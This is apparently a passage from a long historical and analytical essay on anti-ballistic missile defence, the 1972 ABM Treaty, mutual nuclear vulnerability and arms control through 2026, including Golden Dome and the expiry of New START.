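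The system, called Sentinel, had little to do with the argument that preceded it. Time's *The ABM* noted that McNamara had admitted to only "marginal grounds" for it. The article attributed Johnson's decision at least as much to domestic politics as to international factors, and some joked that Sentinel was really a defence against American Republicans.

In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* why they expected even this light system to fail. An attacker can release metal-coated balloons along with each warhead. In space, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path at the same speed, so a radar may be unable to tell them apart. The attacker can also scatter thin wires that reflect radar waves, or explode a warhead early to blind the radars. Garwin and Bethe thought China could manage such measures, and they expected Sentinel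 to create pressure for a heavier system and provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles.

Decoys make the defence in the interceptor example much less effective. If each of the 40 surviving warheads travels with nine decoys that the radars cannot distinguish from it, the 100 interceptors face 400 objects. They destroy about eight warheads, and 32 get through.

Decoys are a smaller problem for a defence that can wait until warheads enter the atmosphere, because air slows light objects more than heavy ones. Bethe used this distinction in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 1969. Time reported that he criticised Spartan, the long-range interceptor that worked in space, but accepted using the short-range Sprint to protect missile silos. A missile in a hardened silo can survive a nearby explosion that would devastate a city, so its defenders can let warheads come much closer.

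Critics argued both that city defences would not work and that they were dangerous. These claims are compatible if planners prepare for the worst. McNamara had said in San Francisco that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case", and a Soviet planner following the same rule would expect American interceptors to work better than they probably would. The danger then comes from how cautiously governments plan, so the case against defence depends less on physics than Garwin and Bethe's argument might suggest.

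President Nixon replaced Sentinel in March 1969 with Safeguard, a plan for a dozen sites, the first of which would protect missile fields. The Federation of American Scientists (1969), which had opposed Sentinel, came out against Safeguard within a week. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System* records that Hubert Humphrey, whom Nixon had defeated for the presidency, had warned that Sentinel would upset the nuclear balance and force another round of arms building. In August the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour.

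### The bargain

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. William Burr's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001) uses declassified records to trace how the two governments reached a treaty, a process less orderly than the theory of strategic stability suggests. In April 1970 the Americans offered to limit each side to one ABM site around its capital. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, may have expected a refusal that would help him win money from Congress for more sites, but the Soviet delegation was interested almost at once.

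The White House spent the next year trying to back out of its own offer. The United States was building sites around missile fields, not around Washington. In March 1971 it proposed four sites for itself, to protect missiles, and only one for the Soviet Union, around Moscow. The Soviet delegates thought this absurd. The Americans reduced their demand to three sites and then two. Kissinger confessed to Harold Brown, by then a member of the delegation, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He wanted to keep the demand because the administration had asked Congress for the money and because it put pressure on Moscow.

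His own staff had estimated in January 1971 that a four-site Safeguard system would save only about ten more missiles than no defence against the worst Soviet threat they foresaw for 1979. By Schelling's test, defending silos was desirable, but Safeguard would have protected them poorly.

On 30 November 1971, the Soviet negotiator Aleksander Shchukin proposed what became the treaty's defining prohibition, an explicit ban on a defence of the whole country. Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, thought the wording too broad to replace detailed limits, but told Kissinger it was evidence that the Soviet Union accepted the "theory of mutual deterrence".

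The number of sites remained in dispute until April 1972, when the two delegations flew to Lapland for cross-country skiing. On the flight back, Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, discussed with two Soviet colleagues a plan for one site around each capital and one around a missile field. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, read the same terms to Kissinger in Moscow about a week later. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 26 May.

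### What the treaty prohibited

The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), whose official text is reprinted in "The World and Japan" Database, starts from the premise that nuclear war would be devastating for all mankind. It justifies limiting ABM systems as a way to slow the race in offensive weapons and lower the risk of nuclear war. Although the treaty was the arms controllers' greatest success, it still used the older language of disarmament, and the two governments declared their intention to work towards nuclear disarmament and "general and complete disarmament" (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

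In Article I, each side promises not to deploy a nationwide ABM defence and not to provide "a base" for one. The second promise mainly concerns radars. The State Department (1972) explained to Nixon that this promise would cover even radars deployed for other purposes if they could support a nationwide defence. Large radars take years to build, but a country that already had them could add interceptors fairly quickly.

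Article III lists the exceptions. Each country could have two defended areas, each with a radius of 150 kilometres, one centred on its capital and the other containing missile silos. Each area could have no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, and the centres of the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. Further rules limited the number and power of the radars. The Americans could keep the site they were building at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but had to dismantle the one they had started at Malmstrom, Montana.

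Each site could therefore have as many interceptors as the country in the example, but a hundred interceptors can blunt retaliation by 40 warheads only if they cover every city the victim might attack. If they are all near Moscow, the victim can aim at cities farther away.

Article V prohibited developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. It also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. Laboratory research remained legal. The negotiators argued at length over future inventions such as lasers, because Shchukin objected to prohibiting something unknown. They eventually defined an ABM system by its purpose and wrote that such systems "currently" consisted of interceptors, launchers and radars. In a separate agreed statement, they promised to discuss specific limits if anyone created a system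 based on "other physical principles".

Other articles barred indirect ways of building a national missile defence. Neither side could give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles, and new early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. Each government would use its own satellites and other equipment to check the other's compliance, and neither could interfere with the other's equipment. The treaty had no time limit, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

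A protocol signed in 1974 reduced the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept Moscow and the United States kept Grand Forks, and each could change its site's location once. Congress soon shut Grand Forks down, leaving the United States with less defence than the treaty allowed.

### A ban without a doctrine

Many writers say that the treaty "codified" mutual vulnerability. The usual reasoning, given in the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, is that without effective national defences, each superpower remained vulnerable to the other's retaliation and so had reason not to attack first. The narrative in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* similarly states that each country leaves "unchallenged the penetration capability" of the other's retaliatory missiles.

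The treaty never mentions deterrence, retaliation or vulnerability. Its preamble gives reasons, such as slowing the arms race, that a government could accept without believing its citizens ought to remain hostages. Kissinger used the same reasoning in June 1972, when he told members of Congress that limits on defence reduced the incentive to keep deploying offensive systems. Three years earlier he had privately advised Nixon that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet ability to retaliate.

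Smith's inference about Soviet beliefs is also uncertain. CIA analysts thought in August 1970 that Moscow had cut back its own ABM plans, probably because it recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm or exhaust the system. Even a government that does not think vulnerability desirable has good reason to trade away defences it doubts will work, especially if its rival has better electronics.

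The treaty also left open two of the three ways to rescue hostages. Both countries could still build shelters and plan evacuations, and both could build missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's before launch. Defences against bombers also remained legal. "Codified" is therefore accurate in one legal respect, because each government gave up the right to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles. The word is misleading if it suggests that the two governments had signed a statement of Schelling's theory.

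In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John Maurer found that the treaty's American supporters did not agree on a theory either. He distinguishes three purposes of arms control. Advocates of disarmament want to reduce weapons and the influence of those who promote them. Advocates of stability want to restrict weapons that reward striking first. Advocates of advantage want to restrain a dangerous rival more than their own country.

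Smith and the secretary of state, William Rogers, wanted to limit ABM systems because they considered them destabilising. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics to produce a much better system than the Soviet Union could build. Laird and Packard supported strict limits in late 1969 because Congress seemed unwilling to pay for more than two sites and they did not want the Soviet Union to get ahead. When Congress seemed more willing to pay the next summer, they regretted the offer of strict limits. They later proposed placing short-range interceptors beside every American missile silo while the Soviet Union kept its single site, which even Nixon considered excessive.

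Maurer argues that the compromise worked because the two camps had different time horizons. Smith's side won immediate limits that it hoped would last for ever. Laird's side won permission to continue research and some testing, and a withdrawal clause that the Soviet delegates had thought unnecessary, so it could wait for the technology and the politics to improve. By the 1980s supporters of disarmament had joined the coalition, arguing that limits on defence would make deep cuts in offensive weapons possible.

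These findings concern motives, and a treaty can stabilise deterrence even if some of its designers wanted something else. Maurer also has much better evidence about Washington than about Moscow. But his account explains why the withdrawal clause mattered so much, because some of the people who helped to design the treaty had never intended it to be permanent.

### Schelling's disappointment

Schelling called the treaty "a remarkable story of intellectual achievement transformed into policy", as Michael Krepon quotes him in *Killing the ABM Treaty* on Arms Control Wonk. By the time Schelling published "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" in the winter 1985/86 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, he thought negotiators no longer asked which kinds of weapon made war more likely and argued instead about how many each side should have. According to Krepon, the domestic political rewards of treaty-making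 also disheartened Schelling.

The interim agreement that accompanied the ABM Treaty froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides then added warheads, which the silo arithmetic shows to be dangerous. Schelling had warned about this mistake in 1960, when he pointed out that a ceiling on missile numbers could make a first strike easier.

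The growth in warheads also counts against the preamble's prediction that limits on defence would help to curb the offensive race. Kosygin had predicted in London that money saved on defence would go into offensive systems. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) disputes McNamara's account of the arms race more generally. The growth shows that fear of the other side's defences was only one of several reasons for building warheads. Defences could still have been harmful, since a race in both kinds of weapon might have produced even more warheads.

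Krepon considers Schelling's verdict premature. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to deep cuts soon afterwards, and the START II treaty of January 1993 provided for eliminating land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In Krepon's view, the ABM Treaty had made this possible, because neither side had to worry that its smaller force would face a national defence.

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative put the treaty under strain. This research programme for weapons that could stop a large missile attack included defences in space, which Article V forbade either side to develop or test. Government lawyers argued that the agreed statement on "other physical principles" allowed testing of new kinds of system. Participants in the treaty negotiations disputed this reading, and the Clinton administration returned to the stricter one.

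### Leaving the treaty

President George W. Bush announced on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty. He argued that the hostility behind it had ended with the Soviet Union, and that Washington and Moscow no longer needed to base their relationship on the ability to destroy each other. He saw the new danger as a missile from a terrorist group or a "rogue state". The Heritage Foundation's *How the ABM Treaty Obstructs Missile Defense* had set out the legal obstacles. Article I ruled out protecting the whole country, Article III as amended allowed only one site, and Article V banned even testing interceptors on ships, on aircraft or in space.

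There is a serious case for a limited defence against countries with only a few missiles. McNamara had opposed a heavy defence because the Soviet Union could afford to overwhelm it, which a country with a few missiles cannot easily do. Such a country's leaders might also be harder to deter, or might threaten a missile strike to keep the United States out of a regional war. Clinton had tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited defence, but Russia refused. The US withdrawal from the treaty took effect on 13 June 2002, and according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, work began a few days later on a test site in Alaska that the treaty would have banned.

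Acton (2021), in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, calls the withdrawal "an epic mistake" and argues that engineering had held back missile defence more than the law had. When he wrote, the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The treaty would have allowed up to 100 in North Dakota, with roughly the same effect. This makes the practical gain from leaving look small, but it answers only part of Bush's case, because Article I prohibited a national defence and Article V restricted testing.

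The harm from ending the treaty is harder to measure. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented an intercontinental glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo as responses to the end of the treaty. Acton thinks history supports Putin's claim, because Russia first tested the glider in about 2004. The timing is suggestive, but a weapon ready for testing within two years of the treaty's end must have been in development earlier, and Putin had an obvious interest in blaming Washington. China has put multiple warheads on some of its missiles and tested a glider launched from orbit. In 2020 the American general responsible for defending North America said that China wanted the weapons that survived an American first strike to be able to get through American defences.

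The abandonment of START II is the Russian decision most clearly linked to the withdrawal. The Russian parliament had ratified the treaty in 2000 on condition that the ABM Treaty survived. Russia abandoned START II in June 2002, as Krepon recounts, and went on to deploy heavy, silo-based missiles with multiple warheads. But START II had never entered into force, and Russia might have deployed such missiles anyway because of cost. Some arms control also continued. In May 2002, five months after Bush announced the withdrawal, he and Putin signed a treaty to reduce their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each.

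Krepon believes that Bush could have negotiated an amendment instead of withdrawing, and Acton wants the United States to offer new limits in exchange for Russian and Chinese concessions. Either approach has to deal with the fact that promises about whom a defence is meant for do not limit whose warheads it can stop. If 44 interceptors each had an 80 per cent chance of success, they would almost certainly stop ten North Korean warheads, and they would be equally effective against ten Russian or Chinese warheads that had survived an American first strike.

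## Whether governments accepted mutual vulnerability

By about 1970, American and Soviet leaders recognised that each side could destroy the other's cities and that neither could prevent it. There is much weaker evidence that they accepted this condition, in the sense of giving up trying to escape it. Soon after limiting missile defences in 1972, both governments were developing or deploying more weapons suited to attacking the other's nuclear forces.

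The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) that American leaders were always ambivalent about the doctrine, and that Schelling was too. While Schelling was writing about how to make nuclear weapons less dangerous, he was advising President Kennedy on how to threaten the Soviet Union with them.

### A nuclear signal for Berlin

In the summer of 1961, Khrushchev was threatening to end Western rights in West Berlin, which lay a hundred miles inside East Germany. NATO could not defend the city with conventional forces, so the United States relied on extended deterrence, the threat to use nuclear weapons to defend an ally. Kennedy had asked Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, to study the crisis. *Report by Dean Acheson* called it a conflict of wills whose outcome would do much to determine the world's confidence in the United States.

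Schelling's memorandum, "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis", reached Kennedy on the weekend of 21 July. Schelling assumed that the Soviet Union would not believe an early threat of all-out attack. He saw little point in using nuclear weapons to win a local battle, because once they were used the fighting would either pause or grow into general war. He thought a nuclear explosion should instead warn Soviet leaders that worse might follow. Schelling wanted the government to plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", and to decide how many weapons to use based on the message it wanted to send. Gavin reads this as a call to be ready to fire a demonstration shot at Soviet territory, presumably once NATO was losing a conventional battle.

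A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the person making it most. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, gives the example of pedestrians who stop trucks by walking in front of them. The memorandum applied a similar idea to a risk that neither government fully controlled.

Suppose Khrushchev would gain 5 points by taking West Berlin, Kennedy would lose 10 if it were taken, and each would lose 1,000 in a general war. Neither would choose war over the city, but any confrontation carries some chance of it. Khrushchev should keep pressing only while he thinks that chance is below about 0.5 per cent, and Kennedy should stand firm while it is below 1 per cent. If Kennedy can raise the risk to 0.7 per cent, Khrushchev should give way first.

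Nobody can measure such a risk, let alone set it so precisely. Gavin points out that Soviet commanders might have mistaken the signal for the start of a general attack. Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defence, later called the plan "a mug's game". If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until somebody decided it was better to strike first with everything.

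According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, he told Kennedy on 10 October that using a few nuclear weapons would greatly increase the Soviet temptation to launch a strategic attack. He concluded that the United States should seriously consider making the first strategic strike, after which it could "in some real sense be victorious".

Gavin is right that Schelling gave conflicting advice. In his work on arms control, the chance that a crisis might get out of hand is a danger to reduce, while in the memorandum it is a source of bargaining power. But only Nitze's plan depended on escaping mutual vulnerability. Schelling's demonstration shot would have frightened both governments because neither could be sure of surviving what came next. The memorandum shows that he could not see how mutual vulnerability alone would protect West Berlin, not that he had stopped believing in it.

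In Vietnam, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official and friend of Schelling, later applied the idea that measured pain could change an opponent's mind. His plans shaped the gradual bombing of the North, but the bombing did not persuade Hanoi to stop supporting the insurgency in the South.

### The lessons of 1914 and 1941

The arms controllers feared an unwanted war partly because they thought mobilisation timetables had caused one in 1914. Gavin objects that most historians now attribute that war to deliberate political decisions. He makes a similar argument about Pearl Harbor. The Roosevelt administration had demanded that Japan abandon its conquests and its alliance with Germany and Italy, and both sides understood that this made war very likely, so the Americans were surprised only by where Japan attacked. Arms races do not reliably lead to war, since Britain and France had the most intense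 naval race of the mid-nineteenth century without fighting each other.

This history weakens the claim that weapons by themselves cause wars. It does less to weaken the narrower fear that vulnerable missiles could turn a political crisis into a nuclear war, because no government before 1945 had to decide within minutes whether to fire its main weapons or lose them.

Interviews with former Soviet officers and officials also provide direct evidence that this fear affected military planning. The Pentagon contractor BDM used the interviews in a study it completed in 1995, which Burr and Savranskaya published in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Virtually all of those interviewed said they had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. Satellite photographs had shown them American missile silos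 that were poorly protected and close together, and the high command concluded that such exposed missiles must be first-strike weapons. Wohlstetter had feared that Thor and Jupiter would give the same impression.

The American war plan, like Soviet planning in the 1960s, included an option to attack first if the other side was preparing to strike. Each side was therefore prepared to start a nuclear war if it thought the other was about to, as Schelling had described in 1958. The study relies on recollections gathered decades later, which can be unreliable, and its Pentagon sponsor was not entirely satisfied with it, but declassified histories confirm that the American plan included the option to attack first.

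### What allies required

Gavin's strongest argument is that commitments to allies made mutual vulnerability hard for the United States to accept. It could have lived with mutual vulnerability if it had wanted only to prevent an attack on itself. But it had also promised to defend Western Europe against larger conventional forces, and it needed West Germany's help to do so. A West German nuclear weapon might have provoked a war with the Soviet Union. To do without one, West German leaders had to believe that the United States would use its own, preferably in Warsaw Pact countries rather than on German soil. This led NATO towards plans to strike Soviet forces early.

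The Berlin example shows why counterforce weapons seemed useful for this purpose. If the United States could destroy enough Soviet missiles to cut its loss in a general war from 1,000 to 500, Kennedy could stand firm until the chance of war reached 2 per cent instead of 1. If the Soviet Union then halved its expected loss, Khrushchev could press on until the chance reached about 1 per cent. Kennedy could still hold out longer, but both leaders would tolerate twice as much risk as before.

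NATO could have built a larger conventional army instead, as Nitze wanted. European governments were reluctant to pay for one, and some worried that a strong conventional defence would mean the Americans never intended to use nuclear weapons to defend them. Gavin credits the eventual Berlin settlement to a political bargain. By 1963 the United States had committed to keeping West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear force, and the Soviet Union had dropped its demands on West Berlin.

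Secure retaliatory forces created another problem for allies, which Glenn Snyder described in 1965 and political scientists call the stability–instability paradox. If neither superpower expected an all-out nuclear war, the Soviet Union might have felt freer to exploit its advantage on the ground in Europe.

India and Pakistan provide the clearest case. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. By the following spring, Pakistani troops had occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. Their commanders seem to have expected fear of nuclear war to prevent a large Indian response. India fought for about two months to recover the heights, using aircraft and heavy artillery, but ordered its forces not to cross the line. Hundreds of soldiers died on each side.

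The war only partly fits the paradox. Both governments evidently thought they could fight without causing a nuclear war. But if nuclear war had seemed impossible, India would have had less reason to stay on its own side of the line. Pakistan's plan required the nuclear balance to be stable enough that a limited attack looked safe, but dangerous enough that India would not widen the war.

### New weapons after the treaty

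President Nixon signed the ABM Treaty without believing in the theory behind it. According to Gavin, declassified records show that Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and thought the United States could gain politically by playing "recklessly" in a crisis. Kissinger told a meeting on nuclear weapons that political conditions, not the arms race as such, had caused all crises.

Over the next two decades, the United States spent heavily on weapons that could threaten Soviet forces, and the Soviet Union introduced a new missile aimed at Western Europe. Four of these weapons show how poorly the simple distinction between stabilising and destabilising weapons fitted what the two governments built:

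| Weapon | How well it could survive an attack | What it threatened |
|---|---|---|
| MX (American) | Poorly, because it carried ten warheads in a fixed silo | Soviet missile silos |
| Trident D-5 (American) | Well, because it was on a submarine | Soviet missile silos as well as cities |
| Pershing II (American, based in West Germany) | Fairly well once its mobile launchers had dispersed | Command posts and other military targets within a few minutes' flight |
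| SS-20 (Soviet) | Fairly well once its mobile launchers had dispersed | NATO bases and cities in Europe |

By Schelling's test, the MX was the worst of the four because it was both a valuable target and well suited to attacking silos. Schelling had also warned that submarine missiles might become accurate enough to threaten the other side's retaliatory force, and the Trident D-5 was that accurate. It made the United States more secure against a first strike but the Soviet Union less secure.

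Soviet officials could argue that the SS-20 missile met American standards for stability. The historian Susan Colbourn, whom Gavin quotes, notes that American negotiators had recommended two of its features, mobility and reduced vulnerability. West European governments nevertheless feared that a threat to Europe alone might separate their security from America's. NATO responded with the Pershing II and cruise missiles, and the deployments contributed to the last great crisis of the Cold War.

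The superpowers also kept competing inside the arms control talks. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), both used the phrase "strategic stability" to justify what they wanted from the negotiations that produced the 1991 START I treaty. They disagreed about what it should mean in practice, and Washington's version prevailed, which helped tip the nuclear balance in its favour.

The Soviet missile build-up did not rest on a belief that nuclear war would be tolerable. A Soviet defence ministry study concluded in 1968 that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In a 1972 exercise, Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industry. A general who was present remembered him trembling when asked to push a button, and asking whether it was definitely an exercise.

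Burr and Savranskaya's documents suggest why the Soviet build-up continued anyway. Military leaders believed that the Americans were trying to stay ahead. They understood the American objection to heavy land-based missiles but found them cheaper to build, and geography made it harder for them to rely on submarines. Powerful defence industries also produced more weapons than the armed forces had requested. The result looked to many Americans like preparation for a first strike. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s as largely a reaction to the Soviet one.

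The political scientist Brendan Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, thinks American leaders had rational reasons to compete. He studied their decisions from 1969 to 1979 and concluded that they saw mutual assured destruction as delicate, since new technology could upset it. A country had to keep improving its forces to remain safe, and it might gain by making a rival doubt that the rival's own forces would survive. That doubt could strengthen deterrence, reassure allies or force the rival to spend money on weapons it was bad at making.

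Green's account also explains why the same leaders wanted arms control. The United States had better technology than the Soviet Union, but its government had a harder time getting Congress to fund large numbers of weapons. A treaty that limited the number of weapons but not their quality therefore suited the United States. James Schlesinger, a US defence secretary in the 1970s, told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made verification harder.

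Green and Austin Long, a specialist on nuclear forces, have argued that the United States came closer to threatening the Soviet deterrent than outsiders realised. It learned to follow Soviet missile submarines, which were noisier than its own, and the Soviet Union could rely less on a submarine that might be followed. The United States also worked on finding mobile missiles. Green and Long found that these efforts worried Soviet leaders.

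### What the competition achieved

Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser were leading members of a school that interprets this record differently. According to their "theory of the nuclear revolution", neither side can gain a meaningful military advantage once both have large forces that can survive an attack. Leaders may refuse to believe this, and generals and arms manufacturers may benefit from ignoring it, but in this view extra weapons will not protect a country's cities.

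Glaser defended this view in Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues' *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021), a discussion of Green's book. He argued that different kinds of nuclear force protect one another. Suppose Soviet submarines near the American coast could hit bomber bases in about 10 minutes, while missiles from Soviet territory needed 30 minutes to reach American silos. If both were launched at once, the explosions at the bomber bases would give the missile crews about 20 minutes' warning. If the submarines waited so that all the warheads arrived together, the bombers would have about half an hour to take off. Even if both attacks succeeded, American submarines would still be at sea.

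Glaser conceded that Soviet submarines had been more vulnerable than published studies indicated, and that Soviet planners had some reason to worry about the future. But Soviet silos were still hard to destroy when the submarines were most exposed, and the Soviet Union began deploying mobile missiles as the silos became less safe. Green himself found that mutual assured destruction lasted throughout the Cold War.

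In the same discussion, Fiona Cunningham, a specialist on Chinese strategy, raised a question that Green's documents do not answer: how did American leaders expect a superior arsenal to help them in a crisis if the Soviet Union could still destroy a handful of American cities? President Eisenhower had seen little use for nuclear superiority even when the United States was far ahead. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, he told the British foreign secretary that using nuclear weapons meant crossing "a completely different line".

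Green would reply that a government can benefit from its rival's uncertainty without being confident of winning. The Soviet interviews suggest that American weapons created such uncertainty, but the effects were dangerous. Soviet commanders put more emphasis on launching their missiles on warning, and attacking first remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. They also explored a system that could launch missiles automatically after a nuclear explosion, though former officials disagree about whether it entered service.

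Jervis's school is right that neither superpower escaped vulnerability, but it goes too far if it treats the competition as merely wasteful, because the competition changed budgets, alliances and the danger of a mistaken launch. Green usefully qualifies the theory by suggesting that nuclear weapons restrain governments less the further a decision is from using one. Fear of retaliation may stop a president from ordering a first strike but not from buying missiles that would make one more effective.

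### Russia, the United States and China in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead. In July, Woolf (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that the two countries were not negotiating new legally binding limits.

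Early reports described an informal agreement to respect the old limits for six months. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, pointed out that without inspections or agreed definitions, each side could do much as it liked. They expected American submarines to begin carrying more warheads. On 5 August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main provisions in force, but that Washington had shown no interest because it wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two governments were not discussing the subject.

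Russia accepts mutual vulnerability with the United States in practice, mainly by making sure that the United States stays vulnerable too. Russia has no obvious way to protect its cities from an American attack, and the glider, cruise missile and torpedo that Putin presented in 2018 would help a Russian attack get past American defences. Long (2018), in *Red Glare*, attributed Russia's desire for such weapons, when it already had more than 1,500 deployed strategic warheads, partly to the Soviet experience of the Second World War. Accepting mutual vulnerability has not made Russia cautious about smaller wars. It has used nuclear threats to discourage NATO from intervening in Ukraine, which is closer to Schelling's Berlin memorandum than to his work on arms control.

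The United States does not accept vulnerability to Russia or China as a goal of policy. After leaving the ABM Treaty, it described its missile defences as protection against countries such as North Korea and relied on deterrence against Russia and China. President Trump changed this policy in January 2025 by ordering a shield against attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", a programme now called Golden Dome. The order also promised to guarantee America's ability to retaliate, which would leave other countries' populations hostage while the shield protected Americans.

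The shield is far from being built. Its most ambitious part would place interceptors in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch. Scoles (2026) reported in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that companies were competing to build the interceptors but that no such constellation yet existed. In October the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) argued in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that neither the technology nor the money was adequate.

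The main difficulty is that satellites in low orbit are constantly moving, so most are out of reach of any given launch site. An American Physical Society panel estimated that stopping one modern solid-fuel missile could require at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*. Ten missiles fired together from one area might require ten times as many, because each missile would need its own interceptor within reach at that moment.

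The Pentagon put the cost of the missile shield at $185 billion and the Congressional Budget Office put it at $1.2 trillion, according to *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026) by Bureaucracy Times, a small news site. The site added in October that Congress had not yet passed the measure meant to fund the programme in 2027. Americans therefore remain vulnerable to Russian and Chinese missiles, but their government's stated aim is to end that vulnerability.

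For decades, China was the best example of a government that accepted vulnerability. It kept a small force for retaliation and did not try to match the superpowers. Cunningham remarked in 2021 that a book testing the theory of the nuclear revolution on China would probably be called "The Revolution that Succeeded". But by then China was building large fields of missile silos. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and above 600 in 2024, and expected it to exceed 1,000 by 2030.

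This growth does not necessarily mean that China has changed its mind. Suppose an American first strike could destroy 90 per cent of its warheads. A force of 200 would have 20 left, and the United States has enough interceptors in Alaska and California, 44, to fire two at each. If each interceptor had an 80 per cent chance of success, fewer than one warhead would get through on average. A force of 600 would have 60 left, and about 25 would get through. A Chinese government that wanted only to preserve its ability to retaliate would have good reason to expand its force, especially if it took Golden Dome seriously.

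The same weapons could also make China more willing to risk a conventional war over Taiwan, as the stability–instability paradox suggests. The available evidence suggests that China still accepts its own vulnerability to the United States and Russia but is no longer willing to leave its ability to retaliate in doubt. American governments have been reluctant to say publicly that they accept vulnerability to China.

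On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and did not mention talks on a three-way treaty to reduce arsenals. China has consistently rejected such talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

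The declaration states that nobody can win a nuclear war, but it does not commit China, Russia or the United States to remaining vulnerable. *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says the leaders committed themselves to "maintaining strategic stability", without defining the term. According to the same report, Xi called for the complete prohibition and eventual destruction of nuclear weapons. Putin acknowledged after the meeting that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

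## The charge that arms control made the danger permanent

The leaders who met in Shenzhen in November 2026 promised to maintain strategic stability but set no date for giving up any weapons. Critics have long said that arms control leads to this result, and they make three arguments. The first is that a small annual risk of nuclear war eventually adds up to a near certainty. The second is that arms control made the arsenals look manageable, which made them respectable and drove abolition out of serious politics. The third is that leading arms controllers had ties to the organisations that developed the weapons and gave advice that suited those organisations.

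### How a small yearly risk adds up

If the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year, the chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one war in *n* years is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Chance of war within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.5% | 5% | 22% |
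| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 99% |

If the risk of war is 1 per cent a year, war is more likely than not within 69 years. A lower annual risk only postpones that point, and a hostage arrangement with no end date leaves unlimited time to reach it. The arrangement can therefore look safe to each government that inherits it and still be very likely to fail eventually.

The weak point is the assumption that *p* never changes. If the risk is instead 1 per cent a year in the first decade and halves every ten years, the yearly risks add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … percentage points, which never exceeds 20. Even if the weapons existed for ever, the chance of a nuclear war ever being fought would be about 18 per cent. How the risk changes over time therefore matters as much as whether the weapons exist.

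The risk does have to keep falling, and it is hard to think of a political arrangement that has improved steadily for even one century. If the annual risk halved each decade but stopped falling at 0.1 per cent, war would be more likely than not within about five and a half centuries.

Abolition would not bring the risk to zero either, since governments could rebuild the weapons. If deterrence carries a steady risk of 1 per cent a year, a disarmed world carries 0.1 per cent, and disarming adds a one-time 10 per cent chance of war, then disarmament is more dangerous over the first 11 years and safer over any longer period. If better arms control had already cut the yearly risk of deterrence to 0.2 per cent, disarmament would take about 105 years to become the safer choice. The formula therefore supports abolition only if abolition has the lower total risk over the period one cares about, and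 a person who cares about the distant future has more reason to accept a dangerous transition.

### What anyone knows about the yearly risk

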